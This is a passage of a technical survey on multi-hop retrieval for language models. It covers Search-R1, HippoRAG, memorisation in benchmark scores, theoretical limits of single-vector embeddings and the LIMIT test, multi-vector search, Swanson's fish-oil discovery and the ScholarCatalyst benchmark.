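IRCoT relies on a model that happens to write useful queries. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train models to search. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In each attempt, the model reasons in text and can issue a query at any point. The system inserts the top three passages, and the model continues until it answers or runs out of turns. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference, so nobody has to label good queries.

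The transcript of an attempt mixes the model's own words with passages from the search engine. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages from the training calculation, so the model learned only from what it had written. When they left the passages in, the share of exact answers on MuSiQue dropped from 19.6% to 10.8%.

The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for versions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

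| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.3 | 3.1 |
| One search | 29.9 | 5.8 |
| IRCoT | 13.3 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 24.2 | 8.3 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 19.6 |

Search-R1 did well on MuSiQue even though it wasn't trained on any MuSiQue questions. The fourth row shows that practice at answering questions can't explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may come from reading more text, because each further search adds three passages and the one-search system reads only three in total. IRCoT did worse than a single search on HotpotQA here, contrary to what Trivedi and colleagues found. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different models and search methods, but prompting a model to search repeatedly evidently doesn't always help.

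The reward also gives a correct answer from memory the same credit as one the model looked up, so training doesn't specifically encourage finding every document in the chain.

### Linking passages in advance

Repeated search is slow because each step depends on the results of the previous one. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does much of the work during indexing. A language model reads every passage and extracts facts as triples, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello). The first and last phrases of each triple become points in a graph, and the triple links them. Further links connect phrases with very similar embeddings, so two spellings of a name can lead to the same passages.

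When a question arrives, the model picks out its named entities and the system finds the matching points. It then ranks all the points with personalised PageRank, a random walk that follows links but keeps jumping back to the question's entities:

p = c·s + (1 − c)·Tp

p is the share of time the walk spends at each point in the long run, s gives the starting points, and T moves the walk to a random neighbour. The chance c of jumping back to a starting point is 0.5. A passage's score is the sum of the shares for the phrases it contains, with repeated phrases counted each time they appear.

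Suppose the graph has three phrases in a row, Erik Hort, Montebello and the county, and the walk can go in either direction. Starting from Hort, it spends 58% of its time there, 33% at Montebello and 8% at the county. The article on Hort contains the first two phrases and scores 0.92. The article on Montebello contains the last two and scores 0.42. Horton Park has no link to Hort and scores 0. The Montebello article now ranks well after a single search, although it shares no name with the question.

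Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the share of questions for which the top five passages included all the needed ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions centre on named entities, HippoRAG raised this share to 75.7%, from 37.1% with ColBERTv2, an ordinary embedding search. On MuSiQue it rose only from 16.1% to 22.4%, and on HotpotQA it fell slightly. HippoRAG's searches were 6 to 13 times faster than IRCoT's. When HippoRAG was used as the search method inside IRCoT, recall in the top five passages on MuSiQue was 57.6%, compared with 51.9% for HippoRAG alone and 53.7% for IRCoT with ColBERTv2.

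Most of HippoRAG's errors came from extracting entities and facts. If the model doesn't extract Hort's birthplace, the graph has no link for the walk to follow. Reducing a passage to short phrases also discards context. HippoRAG 2, the version in *From RAG to Memory*, therefore adds the passages themselves to the graph. It compares the whole question with the triples, and a language model discards irrelevant triples before the walk begins.

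For the Erik Hort question, HippoRAG 2 moved the article on Montebello up to third place. Horton Park stayed second, probably because passages also get some starting weight for resembling the question. Across MuSiQue, recall at k = 5 was 74.7%, compared with 69.7% for NV-Embed-v2 alone. The original HippoRAG reached only 53.2% with the same embedding model, so within a year better embeddings alone were outperforming it on this test. Neither version has been shown to work on a corpus much larger than the ones tested here, and the three Wikipedia sets had at most about 12,000 passages each.

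### How much of the score is memory

Scores on these tests have continued to rise. *SentGraph* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links individual sentences instead of passages and follows the links when the first results are insufficient. It gave exact answers to 48.8% of HotpotQA questions and 26.8% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 11.0% and 2.4% for ordinary passage search. Much of that gain came from retrieving sentences, which reached 38.6% and 17.0% without the links. The tests used open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may well do better.

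Higher answer scores need not mean better retrieval. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, supplies MuSiQue's paragraphs to the model, so its scores measure reading alone. Even when a system has to search, the model may have learned the answer in training, because the questions come from Wikipedia and so does much of what models learn. In 2025, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) with and without retrieved passages. The F1 scores in the table give an idea of the size of this effect.

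| Test | No retrieval | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.3 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| LV-Eval | 6.0 | 9.8 | 12.9 |

The model earned more than half of HippoRAG 2's score on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue without any documents. It scored only 6.0 on LV-Eval, which replaces keywords and phrases to make memory less useful. That drop is not all due to memory, since scores with retrieval are also very low on LV-Eval, which suggests that the test is harder in other ways.

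Subtracting the first column from the others doesn't isolate the contribution of retrieval either, because a model may answer one step from memory and look up the other. Memory can also improve the search. A model that has memorized that Buddy Hield won the MVP award at the 2015 Diamond Head Classic can search for him without first finding the paragraph on the tournament. On IIRC, another multi-step set, Trivedi and colleagues found that IRCoT raised retrieval recall by 21.2 points but did not improve GPT-3's answers, probably because GPT-3 had already memorized the relevant facts.

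Larger models tend to answer more questions from memory. Without searching, the 7-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues tested gave exact answers to 18.3% of HotpotQA questions. GPT-3.5 scored 30.4% in the original HippoRAG tests, on a smaller sample. High scores on Wikipedia questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would work on a company's private files. Retrieval recall is a better guide, especially for a single search, where the answering model's memory has no effect.

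### When another search is enough

A second search makes it possible to answer the question about the brewery's supplier. Two searches would be enough even in a corpus of a million records, as long as each ranked the right record highly.

The repair works because each step identifies what to look up next. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues contrast questions that allow this with ones like "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" If no passage mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's, a first search can return many professors or many researchers, with no indication of which to look up next. IRCoT's top three results were all the wrong professors. HippoRAG ranked Thomas Südhof first because its walk started from both Stanford and Alzheimer's and reached him from each. But this required a question that named both ends of the connection, which a question would not do for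 the undiscovered link between fish oil and a disease described in a later section.

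## Sets of documents that a single vector cannot return: the LIMIT experiment

An embedding search can fail even when no link is missing. Suppose that two of the 1,000 company records mention sponsoring a rowing club, and a user asks which companies sponsor one. One search should be enough, because the question describes both records directly and two records fit easily within k. The search can still miss them, possibly because d numbers per document are too few to arrange the vectors so that every pair of documents ranks above all the others for some query.

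In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) explored whether there are sets of documents that a single vector cannot return. They used a theorem and LIMIT, a test on which leading embedding models do very badly. Later researchers have confirmed the bad results, but several doubt that the number of embedding dimensions explains them.

### Counting the sets that vectors can return

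The problem already appears with four documents and two dimensions. If the documents sit on a circle at north, east, south and west, a query pointing north-east ranks the north and east documents first. But no query can rank both north and south above east and west. North and south always have opposite scores, so at least one of them scores zero or less, while either east or west scores at least zero. With a third dimension, the four documents can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each of the six pairs has a query that ranks it first.

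In practice, the right documents also need to score higher than the others by a clear gap. Many systems round their vectors to save space, and small changes in wording shift the scores, so a very small gap can easily disappear. The margin, γ, is half the gap.

The theorem in the version revised for the 2026 ICLR conference includes this gap. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, and that every possible set of m documents out of n has a query that scores all m at least 2γ above every other document. If C(n, m) is the number of such sets, then

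d ≥ log C(n, m) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof takes four steps.

1. Take two different sets, S and T, whose queries have the vectors u and w. Some document is in S but not in T, and another is in T but not in S. Let their vectors be a and b. Then u · (a − b) ≥ 2γ and w · (b − a) ≥ 2γ, and adding the two gives (u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ.
2. Because a and b have length 1, a − b has length at most 2. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so u − w has length at least 2γ.
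3. Any two of the query vectors are therefore at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them do not overlap, and all C(n, m) balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
4. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d. So C(n, m) · γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d, and dividing by γ^d and taking logarithms gives the bound.

Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, a gap of 0.2, which they consider roughly typical of real models. A corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the natural logarithm of C(n, m) is 26.9. Dividing this by log 11, or 2.40, gives 11.2, so d must be at least 12. For sets of 100 documents, the natural logarithm of C(n, m) is about 1,018, so d must be at least 425.

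Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. Weller and colleagues expect real models to need several times the theoretical minimum because they have to learn their vectors from text. If they are right, a bound of 425 dimensions is already worrying.

### Without a gap, a few dimensions are enough

The theorem in the first version of the paper did not use a gap and relied on sign-rank instead. Sign-rank is defined for a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, where a plus sign marks a right document for that query and a minus sign marks a wrong one. It is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with those signs. The number of dimensions needed to rank every right document above every wrong one for each query is either the sign-rank or one less.

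Weller and colleagues later acknowledged that mathematicians had worked out the sign-rank for this case in 1985, and that it depends only on m. 2m + 1 dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size, so pairs need only five. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to argue that dimension alone cannot explain the failures on LIMIT. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the required dimension is also independent of corpus size for cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

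The construction behind this result uses polynomials. Each document gets a different number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2m)). If a query's vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, the dot product of the query and document vectors is the polynomial's value at that document's t. A polynomial of degree 2m can change sign 2m times, so for any m documents, some polynomial is positive at their values of t and negative at all the others.

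The gaps, however, are tiny. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated the margin this construction guarantees in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* For pairs from a million documents, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, far too small to survive ordinary rounding. A better arrangement in five dimensions would not help much, because the bound of Weller and colleagues limits γ to 0.0046 there. The important quantity in practice is the number of dimensions needed for a useful gap.

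### The largest possible gap

Bangachev and colleagues found that even with unlimited dimensions, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√m). They also proved that a margin of that size requires on the order of m · log(n/m) dimensions, and that this many is enough.

An averaging argument explains the ceiling. If a query scores each of its m documents at least 2γ above each of the others, it also scores the average of those m vectors at least 2γ above the average of the rest. The query has length 1, so the two averages must be at least 2γ apart. But the average of m documents drawn at random from a large corpus tends to be close to the average of the whole corpus. The expected squared distance is at most about 1/m, because averaging m random vectors divides their variance by m. For some sets, the distance must therefore be at most about 1/√m, so 2γ can be no larger than that.

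This ceiling is reachable. If all the document vectors are at right angles to one another, a query pointing midway between m of them has a cosine of 1/√m with each of those m and 0 with the rest. The query is diluted across several documents in the same way that a chunk about several unrelated subjects is diluted across those subjects.

A gap of 0.2 therefore requires 1/√m to be at least 0.2, so m can be at most about 25. For larger sets from a large corpus, no number of dimensions can produce that gap. Wang and colleagues derive the same limit.

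This undermines two of the four columns in Weller and colleagues' table of bounds, which covers sets of 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 documents. The bounds for 100 and 1,000 are still true, but they give a minimum dimension for a condition that no dimension can satisfy. The figure of 425 is therefore not a useful estimate of how large an embedding must be to return 100 documents. A fairer calculation would use γ = 0.05, about the best margin possible for sets of 100. The formula then gives at least 335 dimensions. The expression m · log(n/m) comes to about 920, but the result leaves out a constant factor, so we can't tell from it whether 1,024 dimensions would be enough.

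The columns for 2 and 10 documents still make sense. For a corpus of a million documents, their bounds are 12 and 52 dimensions, well below the size of ordinary embeddings. The requirement found by Bangachev and colleagues also grows slowly with the corpus. For sets of 10, increasing the corpus from a million documents to a billion raises m · log(n/m) by only 60%.

All these results concern the case where every set of m documents is the answer to some query. People ask for only a tiny fraction of those sets, since the documents in most of them have nothing in common that anyone would ask about. Weller and colleagues reply that logical operators can connect almost any documents, and cite the query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels" from an existing test. As users and search agents write more queries of this kind, embeddings will have to represent more combinations of documents.

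### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test whether real models can return many overlapping pairs of documents. The dataset contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each with a random name and a list of fewer than 50 things the person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. All 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two profiles answer each one.

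The right answers all come from the same 46 people. They form 1,035 possible pairs, and nearly every pair is the answer to some query. The other 49,954 people are distractors. A small version of the test contains only the 46.

The table shows recall in percent. The first six models use one vector per text, while GTE-ModernColBERT uses one per token.

| Model | Dimensions | Small version, k = 2 | Full version, k = 2 | Full version, k = 100 |
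|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 19.4 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 128 per token | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | one per word | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

These scores are low for such simple questions. Even in the small version, the single-vector models had a recall of only 74 to 98% when they returned 20 of the 46 profiles. Picking 20 at random would give 43%.

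High scores on ordinary retrieval tests did not predict high scores on LIMIT. Of the six single-vector models, Qwen3 was the best on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, and the second worst on LIMIT. One difference is that LIMIT often uses the same document in the evidence sets of several queries, while most tests rarely do. On a measure of this overlap, LIMIT scores 28.5 and HotpotQA scores 0.11.

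BM25 does well because the profiles use the same words as the queries. In another version of the small test, Weller and colleagues replaced the words for the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, ending below most embedding models, while Qwen3's fell by 39%.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in a single prompt with all 46 profiles. The full version would be much harder to handle this way, because its 50,000 profiles of about 100 tokens each come to roughly 5 million tokens.

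### Too few dimensions or the wrong training

The theorem cannot explain these scores. It requires only three dimensions for all pairs of 46 documents with γ at 0.1, and the models have at least 1,024.

Weller and colleagues also measured how many dimensions are enough in practice. Without using any text, they adjusted the query and document vectors directly to fit the right answers. Twelve dimensions were enough for every pair of the 46 documents, and 45 dimensions were enough for just over 600 documents. The researchers fitted a cubic curve closely to these results and extended it to 4,096 dimensions, which gave a limit of about 250 million documents.

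That is a very long extrapolation from experiments with at most 45 dimensions, and the curve also depends on the training method. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a common loss that raises the scores of right documents relative to those of all documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. The number of dimensions needed for a positive margin then stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five, almost regardless of the number of documents. They suggest this is because the sigmoid loss, unlike InfoNCE, is lowest exactly when a margin separates right documents from wrong ones.

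Another experiment used a real embedding model, which has to compute its vectors from the text. After training on similar queries about other things people like, the model's recall in the top ten was at most 2.8%. After training on the test queries, its recall reached 98% with 32 dimensions. So 32 dimensions are enough for a model to fit nearly all of LIMIT's answers, but training on similar queries did not enable it to find them.

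Weller and colleagues see the first result as a sign that the task is inherently hard, since training on similar data should have fixed any problem caused by unfamiliar data. But together the two results look more like a failure to learn a general rule than a shortage of dimensions. Other attempts at fine-tuning have had mixed results. According to Agarwal and colleagues, S and colleagues closed much of the gap on LIMIT with task-specific training.

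Recall on LIMIT tends to rise with the number of dimensions. However, Weller and colleagues produced the smaller embeddings by cutting off the ends of longer vectors, which worsens the results of models not trained for it. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, avoided this problem by training a separate model for each size. On tasks similar to the training data, larger embeddings kept improving the results, but by less and less. On other tasks the effect was less predictable, and larger embeddings sometimes did worse. Adding dimensions is therefore a modest improvement at best, and it makes the index larger.

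### A good query vector can exist without being found

For single-vector search to work, the document vectors must allow a good query vector to exist, and the query encoder, the model that turns a question into a vector, must be able to find it. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured these two requirements separately on 20 datasets, including LIMIT.

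One experiment kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to search for the best vector for each query. This amounts to looking for a direction in which every right document scores higher than every wrong one. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal query vectors had a recall of at least 95%, even with the small 768-dimensional DistilBERT as the embedding model. The main exception was a dataset whose queries had a median of 529 right documents. Real query encoders rarely exceeded 50% recall on new queries and often stayed below 25%, even after fine-tuning.

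The fine-tuned encoders had mostly memorised their training queries. On BRIGHT, a set of complex questions that often share few words with their evidence, Qwen3-Embedding-4B reached 98% recall on the training queries and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, its recall was 100% on the training queries and 6.8% on new ones, although it had seen all 46 relevant profiles in training. GTE-ModernColBERT reached 99.8% on the same new queries.

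These results are strong evidence that a lack of dimensions is not the immediate cause of the failures, but weaker evidence that a better single-vector model could be trained. Wikum and colleagues computed the ideal vectors from the answers, so a vector may rank the right documents first without being related to the question's wording in a way that an encoder could learn.

They also proved that learning such a relation can be extremely hard. In an artificial task, each query is a list of keywords, and each document has a short binary code. A hidden rule turns each query into a code, and each bit depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one keyword can therefore change the code completely. A small neural network can represent the rule and achieve perfect recall. But to do better than chance, a learner that uses only averages over the training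 data needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of keywords.

The proof covers many common training methods under certain conditions, but not all methods. A program that can examine individual examples can solve the task quickly with linear equations. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and may not resemble real searches. The proof shows that such a barrier can exist, but whether it explains the low scores on LIMIT or BRIGHT is still unknown.

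### Keeping several vectors per document

GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. Instead of combining a text into one vector, it keeps a vector for every token. To score a document, it takes each vector of the query, finds the most similar vector in the document, and averages these best matches:

score(Q, D) = (1/|Q|) Σ max (q · p), summed over the vectors q in Q, with the maximum over the vectors p in D

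Q is the set of query vectors, |Q| is the number of vectors in it, and D is the set of document vectors. With a separate vector for each word, the vectors for "Hawaiian" and "pizza" in the query "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" can match the same words in a person's profile directly, however many other things that person likes, whereas a single vector has to represent the whole list of likes.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proves that reproducing multi-vector scores with a single vector can require a far longer vector, and *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) sharpens the estimate of how long. But a search only has to put the documents in the right order, which can be much easier than reproducing their scores. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal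 and colleagues (2026) showed that a single vector of modest size can rank the documents correctly in the example used for the first paper's proof.

They then found a different example in which ranking is also hard. A document is relevant if it meets all of c conditions, and it can meet each condition in any of 4c² ways. The number of dimensions a single-vector model needs grows exponentially with c, while the total size of the vectors in a multi-vector model grows only in proportion to c⁶.

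The multi-vector solution has one query vector for each condition. That vector's highest score against any of the document's vectors is 1/(2c) if the document meets the condition in at least one way, and 0 otherwise, so taking the maximum works as an "or". The average of these scores over all conditions reaches 1/(2c) only if the document meets every condition, so averaging works as an "and". Missing a single condition lowers the average by at least 1/(2c²).

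This is consistent with the earlier result that 2m + 1 dimensions are always enough, because some evidence sets in the example must be exponentially large. The proof is therefore not a reason to expect trouble with a question that needs two documents.

Agarwal and colleagues turned the example into ANDOR, a benchmark with 50,000 invented clothing products. A query might be for a product in black, cream or brown, made of denim or satin, for the office or the beach. Each test query has requirements in seven to nine such categories, and exactly two products meet them all. Many of the wrong products fail in only one category.

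Without extra training, GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, had 87% higher recall at k = 100 than Cohere Embed v4, the best of the ordinary single-vector models. Fine-tuning improved both kinds of model but did not close the gap. The most careful comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce single-vector or multi-vector output from the same network. After joint training, its multi-vector output had 62% higher recall at k = 100 than its single-vector output, and about twice the recall at k = 2.

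This comparison rules out differences in training data and most differences in architecture as explanations, but not differences in the amount of stored information. Jina's single vector has 2,048 numbers, while its multi-vector output has 128 per token, or 12,800 for a 100-token description. The theorem does not explain the result, because each test query has only two right products, and five dimensions could in principle rank them correctly. As with LIMIT, the benchmark seems to show mainly that multi-vector models learn this kind of matching more easily.

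### Searches that avoid the problem

These experiments show a limit of search with one vector per query and one per document, not of retrieval in general. Even plain keyword search finds most of the right profiles on LIMIT. Keyword search handles synonyms poorly, so hybrid search, which combines it with vector search, is an obvious candidate, though Weller and colleagues left that for future work. A reranker could also help, since Gemini 2.5 Pro easily matched people to queries. But it would need a better first search, because the best single-vector model put only 19% of the right profiles in its top 100.

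Better chunking would probably also help. A LIMIT profile lists dozens of unrelated likes, which is close to the worst case for a single vector. If a system split each profile into one chunk per like and added the person's name to each, "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" would match two short chunks. In effect, each document would have several vectors, and the one closest to the query would decide its rank. Company records could benefit in the same way if each chunk covered only one or two subjects, so the rowing-club question need not be hard.

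The main drawback of keeping more vectors is a larger and slower index. *No More K-means* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that multi-vector indexes can be orders of magnitude larger than single-vector ones, and that systems often compress them, which loses some detail. The paper's method turns each token's vector into a much longer one with only a few active entries, such as 32, and looks up those entries much as a keyword index looks up words. Compared with ColBERTv2, an established multi-vector model, it built the index 15 times faster and cut search time from 57 to about 20 milliseconds, with better average results.

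None of these methods changes the k/m ceiling on recall, which matters most for questions with large evidence sets, such as how many companies are in Portugal.

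## Facts that matter only together: Swanson's fish oil hypothesis

Even when a question needs only two documents, which fit easily within k, a search can miss both if each looks relevant only when read with the other. The best-known example is from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, combined two sets of medical papers into a hypothesis that neither set contained.

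### Two literatures that did not cite each other

Raynaud's syndrome cuts off blood flow to the fingers or toes, usually in the cold. Some papers on it reported that patients had unusually thick (viscous) blood, stiff red blood cells and platelets that clumped together too easily. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, red cells more flexible and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and nobody had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's until Swanson put the findings together. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he did this by comparing article titles by hand.

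The procedure became known as Swanson's A-B-C model. Here A is Raynaud's, B is blood viscosity or another shared finding, and C is fish oil. The first two steps below roughly follow *EpiphaNet*, which describes a software tool for such discoveries, and the model adds a third.

1. Search for A and note what the papers report about it. The papers on Raynaud's included a few on blood viscosity and red cells.
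2. Search for B, but look only at titles that do not mention A. This led to the papers on fish oil.
3. Check whether any paper already connects A with C. If none does, the connection is a new hypothesis.

Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, use the term "open discovery" for a search that starts from A alone. In closed discovery, the searcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks only for the B that would explain the connection, which is much easier. Accounts differ on whether Swanson's search was open or closed. *EpiphaNet* describes a search that began with Raynaud's, while Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, says it was not open discovery.

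An ordinary search for Raynaud's treatments or for the effects of fish oil would have missed the link, because the papers on each subject didn't mention the other. Searching in steps, as for a multi-hop question, is more promising. But the papers on Raynaud's mention many things besides viscosity, and many things besides fish oil affect viscosity, so a searcher wouldn't know which lead to follow at either step.

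### What later trials found

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

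In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented this trial as support for his method. Later evidence is weaker. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) reviewed 20 trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three on essential fatty acids, which include those in fish oil. It found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement, but most of the trials were of poor quality. Wren's search found only five papers on both Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied a rare blood disorder.

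Kastrin and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they say that clinical research confirmed the hypothesis. The case still matters for retrieval because both halves of a hypothesis worth testing had been published, and no search for one half would have returned the other.

### Too many possible links

Wren tested how easily a program could find the link starting from Raynaud's alone. The program scanned 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, and linked any two subjects that appeared in the same title or abstract. It made 10.9 million links among 112,805 diseases, genes, drugs and other subjects, or about 190 per subject. Following two links from a subject could therefore reach 190 × 190, or about 36,000, subjects if the paths never overlapped. In practice, very common subjects such as "blood", which appeared in 17.5% of the records, put most of the network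 within two steps of almost any starting point.

The program therefore had to rank the candidates. When it counted how many intermediate subjects each one shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. Wren also tried a measure that gives less weight to common subjects. For two subjects X and Y, it divides the share of records that mention both by the share expected from chance:

M(X, Y) = P(X and Y) / (P(X) · P(Y))

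The score for an indirect link is an average over the t intermediate subjects that A and C share, in which each path counts only as much as its weaker half:

score(A, C) = (1/t) Σ min(M(A, B), M(B, C)), summed over the shared subjects B

With this measure, fish oil fell to 1,512th. That was still in the top 1.5% of all subjects, but a researcher working down the list would have had to consider more than a thousand others first. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine in the same way, ranked 166th among the candidates for migraine by the first method and 458th by the second. The test also used records up to 2003, including Swanson's own work, so it did not truly replay 1986.

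*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about modern systems, which can find connecting paths across far more literature than a person can read. Most of those paths are scientifically meaningless, and only experiments can show which of the rest are real.

### When no record is relevant by itself

A question about treating Raynaud's at least names one end of the link. Suppose that each of the 1,000 company records also lists the company's directors, and that exactly two companies share a director, Inês Duarte. A user asks, "Which two companies share a director?" The question names no company or director, and every record looks equally relevant because they all list directors.

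If the search returns 20 records that are in effect random, the chance that they include both of the right ones is

(20 · 19) / (1,000 · 999) ≈ 0.04%

Returning 100 records raises the chance of finding both to only 1%, and an even chance would take about 707. Average recall makes the search look better than it is because it counts searches that find just one of the two records, which happens far more often than finding both but is no use here. With 20 random records, average recall is 2%, about fifty times the chance of finding the pair.

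Neither better embeddings nor a reranker that reads one record at a time would help, because both score each record using only the question and that record's text. If Inês Duarte's name were replaced with another in one of the two records, the other record would no longer be part of the answer. But its text would not have changed, so its score would stay the same. The score therefore cannot show whether a record belongs to a matching pair.

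An index of directors would answer this question, just as a sorted list of main suppliers shows which companies share one, but only if someone had decided in advance to build it. The next user might ask which company's waste could serve as another's raw material, or which two records give conflicting accounts of the same accident. For a relation that nobody foresaw, the system may have to compare all 499,500 pairs. At 1,200 tokens per pair, that is about 600 million tokens, a thousand times the length of the corpus. OOLONG-Pairs, which a later section covers, tests this kind of comparison.

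A search agent could read the records one at a time, searching for each director by name, until it found a match. In random order, it would reach one of the two right records after reading 334 on average, about a third of the corpus. That takes far fewer steps than comparing every pair, but it works only because the two records share a name that the agent can search for. HippoRAG's graph might contain the link through Inês Duarte, but its walk needs a starting point, and the question doesn't provide one.

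### Scoring sets of documents

Another approach is to have a model score several documents together. Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, trained models to do this on three sets of multi-hop questions, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each question, they took the right set of passages and made worse versions by adding irrelevant passages, removing needed ones, or replacing needed ones with irrelevant ones. If H is a better set and L a worse one, the training penalty is

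max(0, g − s(H) + s(L))

where s is the score of a set and g is a fixed gap. The penalty disappears once the better set scores at least g higher. A complete set always counts as better than an incomplete one, even if it also contains an irrelevant passage.

Scoring every possible set is difficult because thirty passages form more than a billion sets, and forty form more than a trillion. Song and Lee's system therefore starts with single passages, keeps the highest-scoring ones, adds one passage to each, and scores each enlarged set as a whole. A small model does this quickly by reusing the vectors from the first search. A larger model then reads the text of the best sets and chooses one.

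This gave 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points more exact answers than a reranker that scored passages separately, even though it passed on an average of only 3.5 passages instead of 5. Combining the two methods gave 0.7 to 3.4 points more than taking ten passages from the reranker. The advantage tended to grow when fewer of the needed passages were directly connected to the question. The combined method took 0.42 seconds per question to choose the evidence and used 5 GB of graphics memory. A language model that selected passages as a set took 2.1 seconds and 22 GB, and IRCoT, which alternates reasoning with search, took 6.2 seconds.

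Scoring sets avoids judging documents one at a time, but only for passages that the first search has already returned. If that search returns 20 random company records, the pair is still missing 99.96% of the time. Starting with single passages is also a weakness, because at least one of the two must score well enough by itself to be kept.

### ScholarCatalyst: finding the papers that inspired research

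*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether search systems can find the earlier papers that a new research project needs. It covers 207 computer science projects whose papers appeared in 2025 and 2026. A language model drafted questions that left out the eventual solution and described what was known and unsolved when each project began, and 184 of the projects' lead authors corrected them. There are 894 questions in total. Each project has one core question about its central problem and one or more about what a particular subfield could contribute.

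The authors then marked the papers that had helped or could have helped, including some they had not known about at the time. Nearly half of these came from outside the project's own subject area. For each question, a system has to find the marked papers in a corpus of 191,000. There are about three for a core question and six for a subfield question. The system can search only papers published before the project's own.

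The table shows recall at k = 20, in percent. The text-pattern agents search titles and abstracts for exact words and patterns. The other agents search with Gemini Embedding 2, and the deep research agents also split the question into parts.

| System | Core questions | Subfield questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23 | 26 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 38 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 37 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1, text-pattern agent | 6 | 9 |
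| GPT-4.1, embedding search agent | 37 | 43 |
| o3, deep research agent | 33 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, text-pattern agent | 52 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, embedding search agent | 51 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, deep research agent | 53 | 50 |

Over all the questions, embedding search with Qwen3 found 48% of the marked papers, and a GPT-4.1 agent that searched with Gemini Embedding 2 found 42%. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that agents do no better than embedding search. The six-point difference is partly due to the choice of embedding model. Gemini Embedding 2 finds about 44% by itself, so the agent found about two points less than its own search tool.

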